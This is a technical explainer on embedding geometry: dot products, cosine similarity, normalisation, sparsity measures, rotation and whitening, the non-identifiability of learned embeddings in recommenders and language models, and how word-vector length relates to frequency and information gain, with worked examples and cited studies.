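# Vector length, normalisation and sparse axes in learned embeddings

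## What length, direction and axes mean in an embedding space

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model assigns to an item such as a word, a text or an image. Language models, search engines and recommender systems all use embeddings. Items with related meanings tend to have vectors that are close together, so a program can compare meanings by doing arithmetic on the vectors. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the usual length of a word's list as 50 to 1,000 numbers.

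Static embeddings, such as those produced by the 2010s programs word2vec and GloVe, give each word one fixed vector, so "mouse" has the same vector whether the sentence is about rodents or computers. Contextual embeddings come from transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. A transformer computes a new vector for every occurrence of a word, so the two senses of "mouse" get different vectors.

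A vector has a length and a direction, and anyone comparing two vectors has to decide whether the length should count. A vector also has a coordinate for each axis of the space. In older word vectors, each axis has a clear meaning. Jurafsky and Martin describe vectors in which each axis belongs to one context word, and the coordinate is a count of how often that word appears nearby. In their Wikipedia counts, "cherry" scores 442 on the axis for "pie" and 2 on the axis for "computer". There may be 50,000 axes, so nearly all of a word's coordinates are zero. Learned embeddings have far fewer axes and few zeros, and Jurafsky and Martin write that these dimensions "don't have a clear interpretation".

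Suppose an embedding space has only two axes, the first for "light" and the second for "food". The word vector u = (0.9, 0.1) is short and almost entirely about light. The word vector v = (2, 4) is long and mixed. Its light component is larger than u's, and its food component is larger still.

### Dot product, length, cosine and distance

The dot product multiplies two vectors axis by axis and adds up the results:

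u · v = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2

The length of a vector, also called its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. For u that is √(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.91, and for v it is √(4 + 16) = 4.47.

A dot product is high when two vectors have large values on the same axes, but also when one of them is merely long, which makes it an awkward measure of similarity. The dot product of u with itself is 0.82, while its dot product with v is 2.2, so by this measure u resembles v more than it resembles itself. Jurafsky and Martin point out that frequent words have longer count vectors, so their raw dot products are higher regardless of what the words mean.

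The usual remedy is to normalise, which means dividing each vector by its own length so that only the direction remains. Normalising turns u into (0.99, 0.11) and v into (0.45, 0.89), both of length 1. The dot product of the two normalised vectors is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|) = 2.2 / (0.91 × 4.47) = 0.54

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. In the textbook's counts, the vector for "information" is more than twice as long as the one for "digital", but their cosine is 0.996, while the cosine of "cherry" and "information" is 0.018. A cosine is a sum over axes, so it can be split into the contribution of each axis. The cosine of u and v is 0.54, of which 0.44 comes from the light axis and 0.10 from the food axis. *Revisiting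 Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) does the same for real word vectors.

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the tips of two vectors. Its square expands into lengths and a dot product:

|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2 (u · v)

If both vectors have length 1, the first two terms are each 1 and the dot product is the cosine, which leaves

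|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

For the normalised u and v this gives 2 − 2 × 0.54, or about 0.91 if the cosine is not rounded first. Distance falls as cosine rises, so on normalised vectors the two measures rank neighbours in the same order. According to OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ*, the company's embeddings have length 1, so both measures give identical rankings, and a plain dot product is a slightly faster way to compute the cosine.

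On raw vectors, distance and cosine can rank neighbours differently. Suppose a third word has the vector w = (0, 0.5), which is short and lies entirely along the food axis. It is 0.98 from u, while v is 4.05 away, so w is the closer neighbour by distance. By cosine, v is closer to u, with a similarity of 0.54 against 0.11 for w.

### Reading a single axis

Researchers often try to interpret an axis by sorting the vocabulary by coordinate on that axis and looking at the top words. On the light axis, v ranks above u, with a coordinate of 2 compared with 0.9, even though v is mostly about food. Normalising both vectors reverses the order, giving u a coordinate of 0.99 and v 0.45.

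Normalising changes the order because it divides each word's vector by its length, which varies between words. A raw coordinate measures how much of an axis a vector contains. The square of a normalised coordinate is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along the axis, which is 99 per cent for u and 20 per cent for v. Either could be the right measure to sort by, but for someone trying to name the axis, sorting by raw coordinates may put words at the top that have large coordinates on every axis.

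### Measuring sparsity

A vector is sparse when a few of its coordinates are large and the rest are near zero; otherwise it is dense. This definition allows many ways to measure sparsity. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) compared fifteen measures then in use.

One sparsity measure that is easy to calculate by hand is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates divided by the length of the vector. (Hurley and Rickard list the inverse, so that higher means sparser.) The ratio is 1 when only one coordinate is non-zero and reaches its maximum of √d when all d coordinates are equally large. For two axes, the maximum is 1.41. The ratio for u is 1.0 / 0.906 = 1.10, close to the sparse end, and for v it is 6 / 4.47 = 1.34.

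Kurtosis puts more weight on extreme values. Hurley and Rickard's version divides the sum of the fourth powers of the coordinates by the square of the sum of their squares. For two coordinates, it runs from 0.5 (dense) to 1 (sparse). The vector u scores 0.98 and v scores 0.68. When the coordinates average zero, multiplying by the number of coordinates gives the more familiar scale, on which values drawn from a bell curve score about 3.

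Normalising a vector changes neither number. It scales every coordinate by the same factor, so the sum of absolute values and the length both scale by that factor and their ratio stays the same. In the kurtosis formula, the factor appears to the fourth power in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The ratio for u is therefore 1.10 both before and after normalising. Hurley and Rickard treat this scale invariance as a property that any decent measure of sparsity should have.

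The ratio depends on the number of coordinates, so it can fairly compare only vectors that have the same number. A rescaled form, the Hoyer measure, runs from 0 to 1 and largely removes this problem. Kurtosis can rise when a vector becomes less sparse. Hurley and Rickard take the vector (0.3, 1, 2) and shift 0.01 from the middle coordinate to the smallest. This makes the values more even, but the kurtosis rises slightly because the largest coordinate dominates the sum. They also found that kurtosis barely changes as a vector grows sparser, then rises sharply near the extreme.

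The word "sparsity" is also ambiguous. The discussion above concerns the coordinates of one vector, but one can also compute kurtosis along a single axis, over all the words in the vocabulary. Normalising can change that figure because each word's vector has its own length. On the light axis, for example, the values 0.9 and 2 become 0.99 and 0.45. A claim that normalising made some embeddings "sparser" may therefore be true of the values along an axis, but not of any word's own vector.

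### Turning the axes

A rotation replaces the axes with another perpendicular set and leaves the vectors where they are. Rotating the axes in the example by 45 degrees gives each word (x, y) the new coordinates (x − y)/√2 and (x + y)/√2. The word u becomes (0.57, 0.71) and v becomes (−1.41, 4.24). Their lengths are still 0.91 and 4.47, their dot product 2.2, and their cosine 0.54.

The rotation has changed how sparse both vectors are. The ratio for u has risen from 1.10 to 1.41, close to its maximum, so a word that was about one thing now looks like an even blend of two. The ratio for v has fallen from 1.34 to 1.26, so v is slightly sparser. Sparsity depends on the axes used to describe a vector, so rotation changes it without changing any cosines. Normalising reorders words on an axis but doesn't make any word sparser or denser.

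The same thing happens in real embeddings. Yamagiwa and colleagues wrote the 300-coordinate GloVe vectors for "ultraviolet" and "light" on two sets of axes that differ only by a rotation. The cosine is 0.485 on both. On one set, a single axis whose top words concern the spectrum contributes 0.296 of this, and most other contributions are close to zero. The other set comes from principal component analysis, which orders axes by how much the data vary along them, and there the cosine is the sum of many small contributions.

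Rotating a model's vectors also tests whether its native coordinates, the axes in which it stores those vectors, are special. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) note that a random direction in a space with many axes has coordinates that look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. If a transformer's axes were arbitrary, the kurtosis across the coordinates of one token (a word or piece of a word) should therefore be about 3. In the model they examined, it was far higher, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same vectors.

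### Centring, standardising and whitening

Normalising a vector requires only that vector. Centring, standardising and whitening, which people often confuse with normalising and with one another, require statistics from a whole collection of vectors. Centring subtracts the collection's average from every vector. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every axis has the same spread. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, stress that standardising leaves the correlations between axes in place. Whitening removes those correlations too and gives each coordinate a variance of one.

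To apply these to u and v, we have to invent a vocabulary that includes them. Suppose its average vector is (0.5, 0.5), its standard deviations are 0.5 for light and 2 for food, and the two axes have a correlation of −0.6 because words about light are seldom about food.

| Operation | u | v | Cosine | Sparsity ratio of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.90, 0.10) | (2.00, 4.00) | 0.54 | 1.10 |
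| Normalising | (0.99, 0.11) | (0.45, 0.89) | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Rotating by 45 degrees | (0.57, 0.71) | (−1.41, 4.24) | 0.54 | 1.41 |
| Centring | (0.40, −0.40) | (1.50, 3.50) | −0.37 | 1.41 |
| Centring and standardising | (0.80, −0.20) | (3.00, 1.75) | 0.72 | 1.21 |
| Whitening, axes kept near the originals | (0.87, 0.08) | (4.25, 3.26) | 0.85 | 1.09 |
| Whitening, principal axes | (0.56, 0.67) | (0.70, 5.31) | 0.85 | 1.41 |

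Centring alone makes two fairly similar words dissimilar, because it moves the origin from which angles are measured. Standardising then stretches one axis relative to the other, which changes the angle again. All three operations can change both cosine and sparsity, but neither normalising nor rotation can change both.

The effect can be very large in trained models. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) sampled 2,000 vectors at random from OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 and found an average cosine of 0.997 between them, which means that nearly all of them pointed the same way. For GloVe the average was 0.192. Whitening brought both averages close to zero. This drop does not by itself show that the new cosines track meaning any better, because the vectors in a centred collection sum to zero, which forces their dot products to average close to zero over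 all pairs.

Papers use the word "whitening" for different operations. *Fusion Embedding* (2026), which describes a shared space for text, images, video and audio, uses it for centring and dividing by the standard deviation on each axis. The system avoids full whitening because that would mix the coordinates together, and it has to work when users keep only the first few coordinates of a vector. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, uses the same word for subtracting the mean, deleting the direction of greatest variation and standardising what remains, which moved the median cosine between papers from 0.833 to −0.010. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that full whitening made every text-embedding model it tested worse, whereas correcting a single direction gave small, reliable gains where the average vector was long.

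Even full whitening can be done in infinitely many ways, because any rotation of white data is also white, as Kessy and colleagues show. They recommend two methods. One keeps each new coordinate as closely correlated as possible with the corresponding old one, and the other packs as much of the original variation as possible into the first few coordinates. The last two rows of the table use these methods. The cosine is 0.85 in both, but u is sparse in one and dense in the other. Whitening fixes the angles between vectors but not the choice of axes, so independent component analysis can look for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible. Instead of a rotation, sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary with many more directions than the space has axes.

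## Theory: which similarities and axes training leaves undetermined

Training may not determine which vectors a model ends up with, so it may not determine the cosines between them either. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) investigated why cosine sometimes works better than the raw dot product in practice and sometimes worse. They found that one common kind of recommender model can make exactly the same predictions with many different sets of embeddings, and that the cosines vary between sets.

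### A recommender model and two ways to penalise it

The data form a table X that records which users watched which films, with a row for each user and a column for each item (here, a film). The model has two smaller tables, A and B, each with a row for every film and k columns. A film's embedding is its row in B. A user's embedding is the sum of the rows of A for the films they have watched. The dot product of the two embeddings is the model's score for that user and film. The full table of scores is therefore XABᵀ, and training adjusts A and B to bring these scores close to X.

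Training also penalises large values, to keep the model from fitting noise. Steck and colleagues compare two standard penalties. Writing ‖M‖² for the sum of the squared entries of a table M, and λ for the strength of the penalty, the quantities to minimise are:

Product penalty: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

Separate penalties: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The separate penalties add up the squared lengths of all the user and film embeddings, while the product penalty depends only on the combined table ABᵀ. Using the product penalty is equivalent to training on inputs with random entries deleted, and Steck and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained with it predicted unseen data better than models trained with the separate penalties.

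With the product penalty, A and B enter the formula only as the product ABᵀ. Doubling the first column of A and halving the first column of B does not change that product, so the predictions and the penalty stay the same. This holds for any column and any nonzero factor, so training does not determine how the axes are scaled.

Suppose a user has the embedding (1, 1) and two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1). The user's scores for them are 2 and 0, and the cosine between the films is 0. Now multiply the films' coordinates by (2, 0.5) and the user's by (0.5, 2):

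| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User | (1, 1) | (0.5, 2) |
| Film 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 0.5) |
| Film 2 | (1, −1) | (2, −0.5) |
| User's scores for the films | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Dot product of the films | 0 | 3.75 |
| Cosine of the films | 0 | 0.88 |
| Cosine of the user and film 1 | 1 | 0.47 |

By cosine, the films have gone from unrelated to nearly identical, but the model's predictions are the same. Swapping the factors gives a cosine of −0.88. We can get any value strictly between −1 and 1, because films at (a, b) and (a, −b) have cosine (a² − b²)/(a² + b²), and we can choose a and b freely.

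The separate penalties remove this freedom. Add a second user at (1, −1), who scores the films at 0 and 2. The squared lengths of the two users and two films then add up to 8. After the rescaling the scores still match, but the squared lengths add up to 17, so training would not settle on the rescaled version. The total is smallest when the users' squared coordinates on each axis add up to the same amount as the films', as they do in the original, where the cosine is 0. The only freedom left is to rotate users and films together, which changes no length or dot product. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, 2019) proves that, in linear networks that compress and rebuild their input, a penalty on squared weights similarly reduces the freedom from all invertible matrices to rotations and reflections.

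The separate penalties determine a unique scaling, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether it gives the best measure of how similar two films are.

### When every film has cosine zero with every other

The strangest case arises when the embeddings have as many axes as there are films. The product-penalty problem then has an exact solution, which uses the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ. This splits the data into perpendicular directions (the columns of V), each with a strength σᵢ. The best product is

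ABᵀ = V · diag(1/(1 + λ/σᵢ²)) · Vᵀ

where the diagonal factors shrink weak directions more than strong ones. Only the product matters, so we may put all of those factors into A and leave B equal to V. But V is a square table whose rows have length 1 and are all at right angles, so every film now has a cosine of exactly 0 with every other film. Two films with nearly the same audience get 0, as do two films with no viewers in common. Steck and colleagues call this "quite a bizarre result".

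If we put the factors into B instead, the model still recommends the same films to each user, but the cosines change. The film cosines are no longer all 0, and the user cosines become those between the rows of the raw table X, which we could compute without training a model.

Real embeddings have far fewer axes than items, so the cosines can't all be 0. To study this case, Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items. They assigned each item at random to one of 5 clusters, gave the items unequal popularity, and had users pick items according to their taste for each cluster. Items in the same cluster should look similar, so the right answer was known. When they trained embeddings with 50 axes, three reasonable scalings of the product-penalty solution produced very different patterns of item cosines, and the separate penalties produced another. They compared these patterns with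 the true clusters by eye and gave no score, so the simulation shows that the choice matters but doesn't measure how much a bad choice reduces accuracy.

One of the paper's remedies is to go back to the original space and compare rows of the predicted table XABᵀ, which rescaling does not change. In the small example, the two users have predicted scores of (2, 0) and (0, 2) under every scaling, so their cosine is always 0. The paper also suggests training on cosine from the start, and correcting for popularity before or during training.

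### The same freedom in word vectors

*Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems* (2015) warned that, without regularisation, user vectors can be squeezed and stretched in arbitrary directions. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) made a more general point about word vectors. In word2vec, GloVe and the older method of latent semantic analysis, word vectors and context vectors affect the objective only through their product. Any invertible matrix, including one that mixes axes, can therefore be applied to the word vectors and undone in the context vectors without changing the objective. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) restates this for the version of word2vec that predicts context words.

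Carrington and colleagues set aside rotations and uniform scaling, which don't affect cosines, and were left with d(d + 1)/2 − 1 free parameters in d dimensions, or 45,149 for vectors with 300 coordinates. To measure the effect of this freedom, they rescaled each axis of trained vectors so that cosines agreed better with human ratings of word pairs. On a test set of 353 pairs, the rank correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.679 for GloVe and from 0.700 to 0.797 for word2vec. They tuned the 300 scales on the same pairs they used for scoring, so gains on new words would probably be smaller.

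In another experiment, however, they rescaled the axes of GloVe at random 1,000 times, and the original vectors scored towards the top of the resulting range. The objective allows all of these versions, but the training run had evidently produced one of the better ones.

### Bouhsine's defence of cosine

In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) accepts the algebra but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. Bouhsine attributes the problem to training with one measure and then comparing vectors with another, and argues that normalising after training is too late to fix it. The proposed solution is to keep vectors at unit length during training, because rescaling them would then usually violate that constraint. Many contrastive models, which learn by pulling matching pairs together and pushing other pairs apart, already normalise vectors within the training objective. Bouhsine's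 examples include CLIP, which matches images with captions.

Normalising afterwards can't restore an angle that rescaling has changed, because it changes only the vectors' lengths, which cosine already ignores. In the example, dividing the rescaled film vectors by their lengths gives (0.97, 0.24) and (0.97, −0.24), and their cosine is still 0.88.

The rest of the argument needs two corrections. One is to the caption of a figure showing two item vectors under different rescalings, which wrongly gives their dot product as identical in every case. Rescaling multiplies both items by the same factor on each axis, so each term in their dot product is multiplied by the square of that factor. This is why the dot product went from 0 to 3.75 in the table above. The dot product between a user and an item does stay the same, because their factors cancel. Switching from cosine to dot product therefore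 doesn't fix the original problem when comparing items with one another.

Bouhsine's proof that unit length removes the freedom to rescale axes is flawed. If an item has unit length both before and after rescaling, the changes to its squared coordinates must add up to zero. Bouhsine concludes that the item must lie at zero on every rescaled axis, but this doesn't follow, because a gain on one axis can cancel a loss on another. Suppose two films are at (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and the axes are multiplied by √1.5 and √0.5. The films move to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which also have length 1. Dividing the users' coordinates by the same factors preserves every score, but the films' cosine changes from 0 to 0.5.

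The proof works if the items are in general position, meaning that their squared coordinates vary enough to rule out such cancellations. A third film at (1, 0) is enough here because the rescaling would stretch it to a length of 1.22. With 1,000 varied items and 50 axes, requiring unit length would rule out every rescaling of individual axes.

Requiring every item to have unit length would not rule out every matrix that mixes the axes. Leaving rotations aside, a linear map on k axes has k(k + 1)/2 free numbers, and each unit-length item supplies one equation. The simulated model, with 50 axes and 1,000 items, has 1,275 unknowns and 1,000 equations. If training depended only on the user–item scores, a model of that size could still change its item cosines while keeping every item at unit length. A word embedding with 300 axes would need at least 45,150 words to determine the map up to rotation,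 and many vocabularies are larger than that.

Bouhsine's practical advice still holds in most large models after these corrections. It is safest where the training objective compares the same vectors that people will compare later. For example, a contrastive model that compares two versions of one image trains the cosine between items directly. In a recommender, the objective contains only user–item products, and unit length constrains the item–item angles indirectly.

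### How far the linear results reach

Steck and colleagues expect the problem to be as large in deep models, "if not larger", because different layers may have different penalties, each leading to its own scaling. They did not test this. A language model most resembles their recommender in its last step, where it takes the dot product of a context vector with a vector for each possible next token and turns the results into probabilities.

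*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows exactly how much freedom remains in next-token models. If two models assign the same probabilities to every next token, have the same number of axes, and use all of them, then some invertible matrix M maps one model's context vectors to the other's, and the inverse transpose of M does the same for the token vectors (measured from a reference token). Word-vector models have the same freedom, and this result extends it to networks of any depth. It builds on *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020), which also found that learned representations came closer to matching up to a linear map as models and datasets grew.

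In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) multiplied the last hidden layer of small trained image classifiers by an invertible matrix and the final weights by its inverse. Every prediction stayed the same, but in a network for handwritten digits the cosine between two images changed by 0.13 on average. In a network for small colour photographs, a stronger distortion, which stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, gave 37 per cent of images a new nearest neighbour. A pure rotation changed neither the cosines nor the nearest neighbours.

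Cain put these matrices in by hand, so the experiment leaves open whether training ever wanders that far. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They looked for the map that best carried one copy's vectors onto the other's, and measured the error left over as a fraction of the width of the space:

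| Maps allowed | Error left over |
|---|---|
| Reordering the axes | 0.219 |
| Rotation, reflection, shift and one overall scale | 0.150 |
| Any linear map | 0.131 |

Rotation and the operations allowed with it achieve most of what any linear map can. The two runs therefore differ much more in how their axes are turned than in how they are stretched. Rotation leaves cosine similarity unchanged, so the larger difference doesn't affect it. This result comes from only one pair of small models, though, and even the best linear map leaves a sizeable error. Marconato and colleagues likewise suspect that training or architecture narrows the range of embeddings models learn, because researchers keep finding regularities in language models that equal predictions alone wouldn't guarantee.

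Inside a transformer, which similarities training leaves undetermined depends on where one reads the vectors. Attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, computes a query vector and a key vector for each token and uses only the dot products between queries and keys. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose therefore changes nothing that attention uses. The usual way of encoding word order reduces this freedom but does not remove it. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes a similar freedom for the value vectors, which carry the information that attention passes on. Yao and colleagues note that KeyDiff, a memory-saving method that discards stored keys according to the cosines between them, could discard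 different tokens in two models that compute the same function.

None of this applies to the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Many transformers pass that vector through RMSNorm, which divides it by the root mean square of its coordinates. Stretching one axis would change the divisor by a different amount for each token, and no fixed adjustment to the weights could compensate. After the division, however, the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. At the end of the network, one can change those gains and reverse the change in a separate output table, which is the rescaling that Steck and colleagues described. Training therefore constrains cosines taken just before the final gains more than those taken just after.

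Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has definite cosines, but they argue that each cosine is a fact about that particular training run. Any broader claim requires showing that the cosine stays stable when the model is trained again.

### Rotation stays free even at unit length

The unit films at (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are both as dense as a vector can be. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes their coordinates to (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are as sparse as a vector can be. If the users are rotated too, every score, length and cosine stays the same. The product penalty, the separate penalties and the unit-length rule favour neither version, so none of them gives any single axis a meaning or makes any vector sparse.

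*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that rotating all the embeddings together doesn't change any unconstrained objective that depends only on dot products or distances between pairs, which covers most contrastive training. The transformer's residual stream has the same freedom, and *ARO* (2026) describes how applying one rotation consistently to the embeddings, every layer and the output table leaves the computation unchanged. RMSNorm's learned gains can restrict this freedom because each gain scales a single axis. According to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), if the gains have to remain separate and differ enough between axes, the only changes allowed are reordering axes and flipping their signs. Folding the gains into the neighbouring weights restores the full set of rotations.

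An objective can be made to favour particular axes. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) penalises each axis by a different amount, which leaves only reflections free. This selects the principal components, which need not correspond to anything a person would name. Wang and colleagues instead forbid negative coordinates. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfy that rule, but rotating them together by less than a full circle makes at least one coordinate negative. In their image experiments, about 90 per cent of each image's coordinates were zero, whereas ordinary contrastive training produced almost no zeros. Images with high values on a given axis also belonged to the same class more often than with ordinary training.

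Even without such a rule, the data may single out some axes. Nelson and colleagues ran independent component analysis separately on their two Pythia models, and it achieved 25 per cent of the improvement that the best rotation gave over reordering the axes alone. Training can also favour some axes for reasons outside the objective. Elhage and colleagues found high kurtosis in a transformer's native coordinates, which is a sign of this. One possible cause is the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates.

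## What the length of a word vector records

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, which makes sense if length is only noise. Length is nearly noise in count vectors, where it mostly reflects word frequency. Among learned embeddings, common words have the longest vectors in some models and the shortest in others. Length can also reflect how distinctive a word's contexts are, or how much training its vector has had.

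### Separating frequency from context

The effects of frequency and context on vector length are hard to separate in ordinary text, because common words tend to appear in more kinds of sentence. Schakel and Wilson (2015), in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, saw signs of both when they trained word2vec on the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 physics papers. Month names nearly always appeared in the date of a conference or school, and the more frequent months had longer vectors. October, with 11 occurrences, had a length of 3.83, and June, with 73, had 5.95. The exception was "may", which occurred 2,229 times, mostly as a verb, and had the shortest vector of the twelve, at 2.23. Over the whole vocabulary, length rose with frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then fell, reaching 1.49 for "the".

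Their explanation is that each occurrence of a word moves its vector in a direction that depends on the surrounding words. These moves add up and lengthen the vector when the contexts are alike, but partly cancel when the contexts vary.

The same researchers tested the two influences separately in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (Wilson and Schakel, 2015). They took 482 million words of Wikipedia and replaced certain words with series of made-up words, or pseudowords. For "squad", a random half of the occurrences became one pseudoword, a quarter became another, an eighth a third, and so on. The pseudowords in a series had roughly the same contexts and differed only in frequency. They then trained the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours. Within each series, vector length rose roughly linearly with frequency, so frequency affects length even when contexts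 don't change.

In a second experiment, Wilson and Schakel held frequency fixed and varied the contexts. They made seven pseudowords from each of eight words and scattered extra copies at random through the text, so that the share of random occurrences ranged from zero to 100 per cent. Vector length fell roughly linearly as that share rose.

Direction changed too, though more gradually. The cosine between the most frequent pseudoword for "the" and the other pseudowords for "the" fell steadily as the latter became rarer, and the other real words showed the same trend. Adding random contexts turned the vectors only moderately until every occurrence was random, when they became almost perpendicular to the originals. Length and direction therefore don't cleanly separate frequency from meaning.

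Wilson and Schakel also scattered a meaningless word, VOID, through the text. Its vector had a length of about 2.5, so a word that carries no information is not at the origin, the point from which length and cosine are measured.

### Information gain

In *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022) worked out that the length of a word's vector in a fully trained skip-gram model should measure the word's information gain, which is how much seeing the word changes which words we should expect around it. Skip-gram is the version of word2vec that predicts neighbours from a word.

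Let p(w′) be the share of the whole corpus made up of the word w′, and p(w′|w) its share of the words found near w. The information gain of w is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between these two distributions:

KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) log [p(w′|w) / p(w′)]

where the sum runs over every word w′. Suppose a language has only two words, each making up half of all text. If they make up 90 and 10 per cent of the words near w, the information gain is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 = 0.37. If they stay at 50 per cent each, it is zero. In the corpus that Oyama and colleagues used, "the" has an information gain of 0.04 and "stenella", a genus of dolphins, has 10.24.

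Skip-gram learns a word vector u for w and a context vector v′ for each possible neighbour w′. For every real neighbour, training draws ν random words from a noise distribution q, and the model has to tell the real one from the random ones. A perfectly trained model gets the probabilities exactly right:

p(w′|w) / [p(w′|w) + ν q(w′)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−u · v′)]

Rearranging gives

p(w′|w) = ν q(w′) exp(u · v′)

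This is a special case of an exponential family, a type of probability distribution that statisticians have studied for decades:

p(w′|u) = q(w′) exp(u · v′ − ψ(u))

Here ψ(u) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every point u in the space now stands for a distribution of neighbours, including points that belong to no word. Oyama and colleagues assume that some point u₀ stands for the corpus as a whole. The information gain of w is then

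KL(w) = (u − u₀) · η − ψ(u) + ψ(u₀)

where η is the average context vector of w's neighbours. In an exponential family, η is also the slope of ψ at u. If we approximate ψ(u₀) by starting from u and keeping terms up to the second order, the linear terms cancel and only the curvature of ψ is left. That curvature is the covariance matrix G of the context vectors, so

2 KL(w) ≈ (u − u₀)ᵀ G (u − u₀)

Training never produces u₀ itself, so Oyama and colleagues replace it with ū, the average word vector weighted by frequency. The right-hand side is then a squared length:

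2 KL(w) ≈ |G^½ (u − ū)|²

After centring and multiplying by G^½, the squared length of a word's vector is approximately twice the word's information gain. They call this transformation "whitening-like". Ordinary whitening shrinks the word vectors along the directions in which they vary most, whereas multiplying by G^½ stretches them along the directions in which the context vectors vary most.

The matrices described in the previous section change the word and context vectors without changing the predictions. They can change the raw lengths by any amount, but they also change G in a way that exactly compensates, so the adjusted length stays the same. Training therefore determines the adjusted length even when it does not determine the raw length.

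### The test on real text

Oyama and colleagues trained 300-dimensional vectors with 100 passes through text8, a corpus of 17 million words from Wikipedia. Among the 1,820 words that occurred more than 1,000 times, a straight line relating information gain to raw squared length accounted for 83 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.83). The R² between squared length and the negative logarithm of word frequency was only about 0.4, so length reflected more than a word's rarity.

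The theory also predicts that the line should have a slope of 1 after the transformation. The measured slope was 0.91 when u₀ was estimated from the vectors for "the", "of" and "and", and 1.38 when it was estimated from the average vector. The second figure is 38% above the prediction, so the formula describes the trend better than its exact slope.

The information gain of a rare word has to be corrected, because it would look high even if the word appeared at random. A word that occurs ten times has about 200 neighbours within a window of ten words on each side, far too few to match the distribution of a vocabulary of 254,000. To measure this bias, Oyama and colleagues shuffled all the words in the corpus, which should bring every information gain to zero, and found that rare words still scored very high. They then subtracted each word's average information gain over ten shuffles from its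 original value. Retraining the vectors on each shuffled corpus would have taken too long, so they corrected squared length by subtracting the third percentile among words of similar frequency.

The correction made length much more useful for picking out specific words. The chance that a randomly chosen proper noun had a longer vector than a randomly chosen verb rose from 66 to 84 per cent. Another test used pairs such as "cat" and "munchkin", a breed of cat, and treated the word with the shorter vector as the more general one. Much of the apparent success of raw length came from frequency, since it was right 94 per cent of the time when the general word was the more common of the two, but only 25 per cent of the time when it was rarer. After the correction, these figures were 76 and 62 per cent.

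The theory seems to conflict with the pseudoword experiment. Words with the same contexts have the same information gain, so they should have equally long vectors, but Wilson and Schakel found that the more frequent ones had longer vectors. Incomplete training may explain part of this, because the length of a vector in a partly trained model depends on how far training has moved it as well as on where it would end up. On a much larger Wikipedia corpus, Oyama and colleagues reproduced the straight line with 100 passes but not with 10. After 10 passes, words that occurred fewer than 100 times had unusually short vectors. Wilson and Schakel also made 10 passes, but all their pseudowords occurred at least 128 times, and they used the other version of word2vec.

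### From skip-gram to language models

The derivation needs only the exponential family, so it extends to any network that ends in a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. In a language model, u becomes the final vector for one position in a text, and its information gain is how far the predicted distribution of words at that position departs from the average prediction. Oyama and colleagues tested this on 2,000 sentences with four models released between 2018 and 2023:

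| Model | R² with raw squared length | R² after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.183 | 0.003 |
| RoBERTa | 0.557 | 0.196 |
| GPT-2 | 0.054 | 0.431 |
| Llama 2 | 0.112 | 0.127 |

They conclude that the relationship holds approximately, but most of these values are weak. The transformation the theory requires improves the fit for two models and worsens it for the other two. A likely reason is that the approximation works only near u₀, while a language model's predictions are often far from average. After "the United States of", for example, nearly all the probability falls on one word.

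### Why common words are long in some models and short in others

Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, trace the difference to where a model stores word frequency. Many models give the probability of a word w in a context c as

p(w|c) = π(w) exp(w · c) / Z(c)

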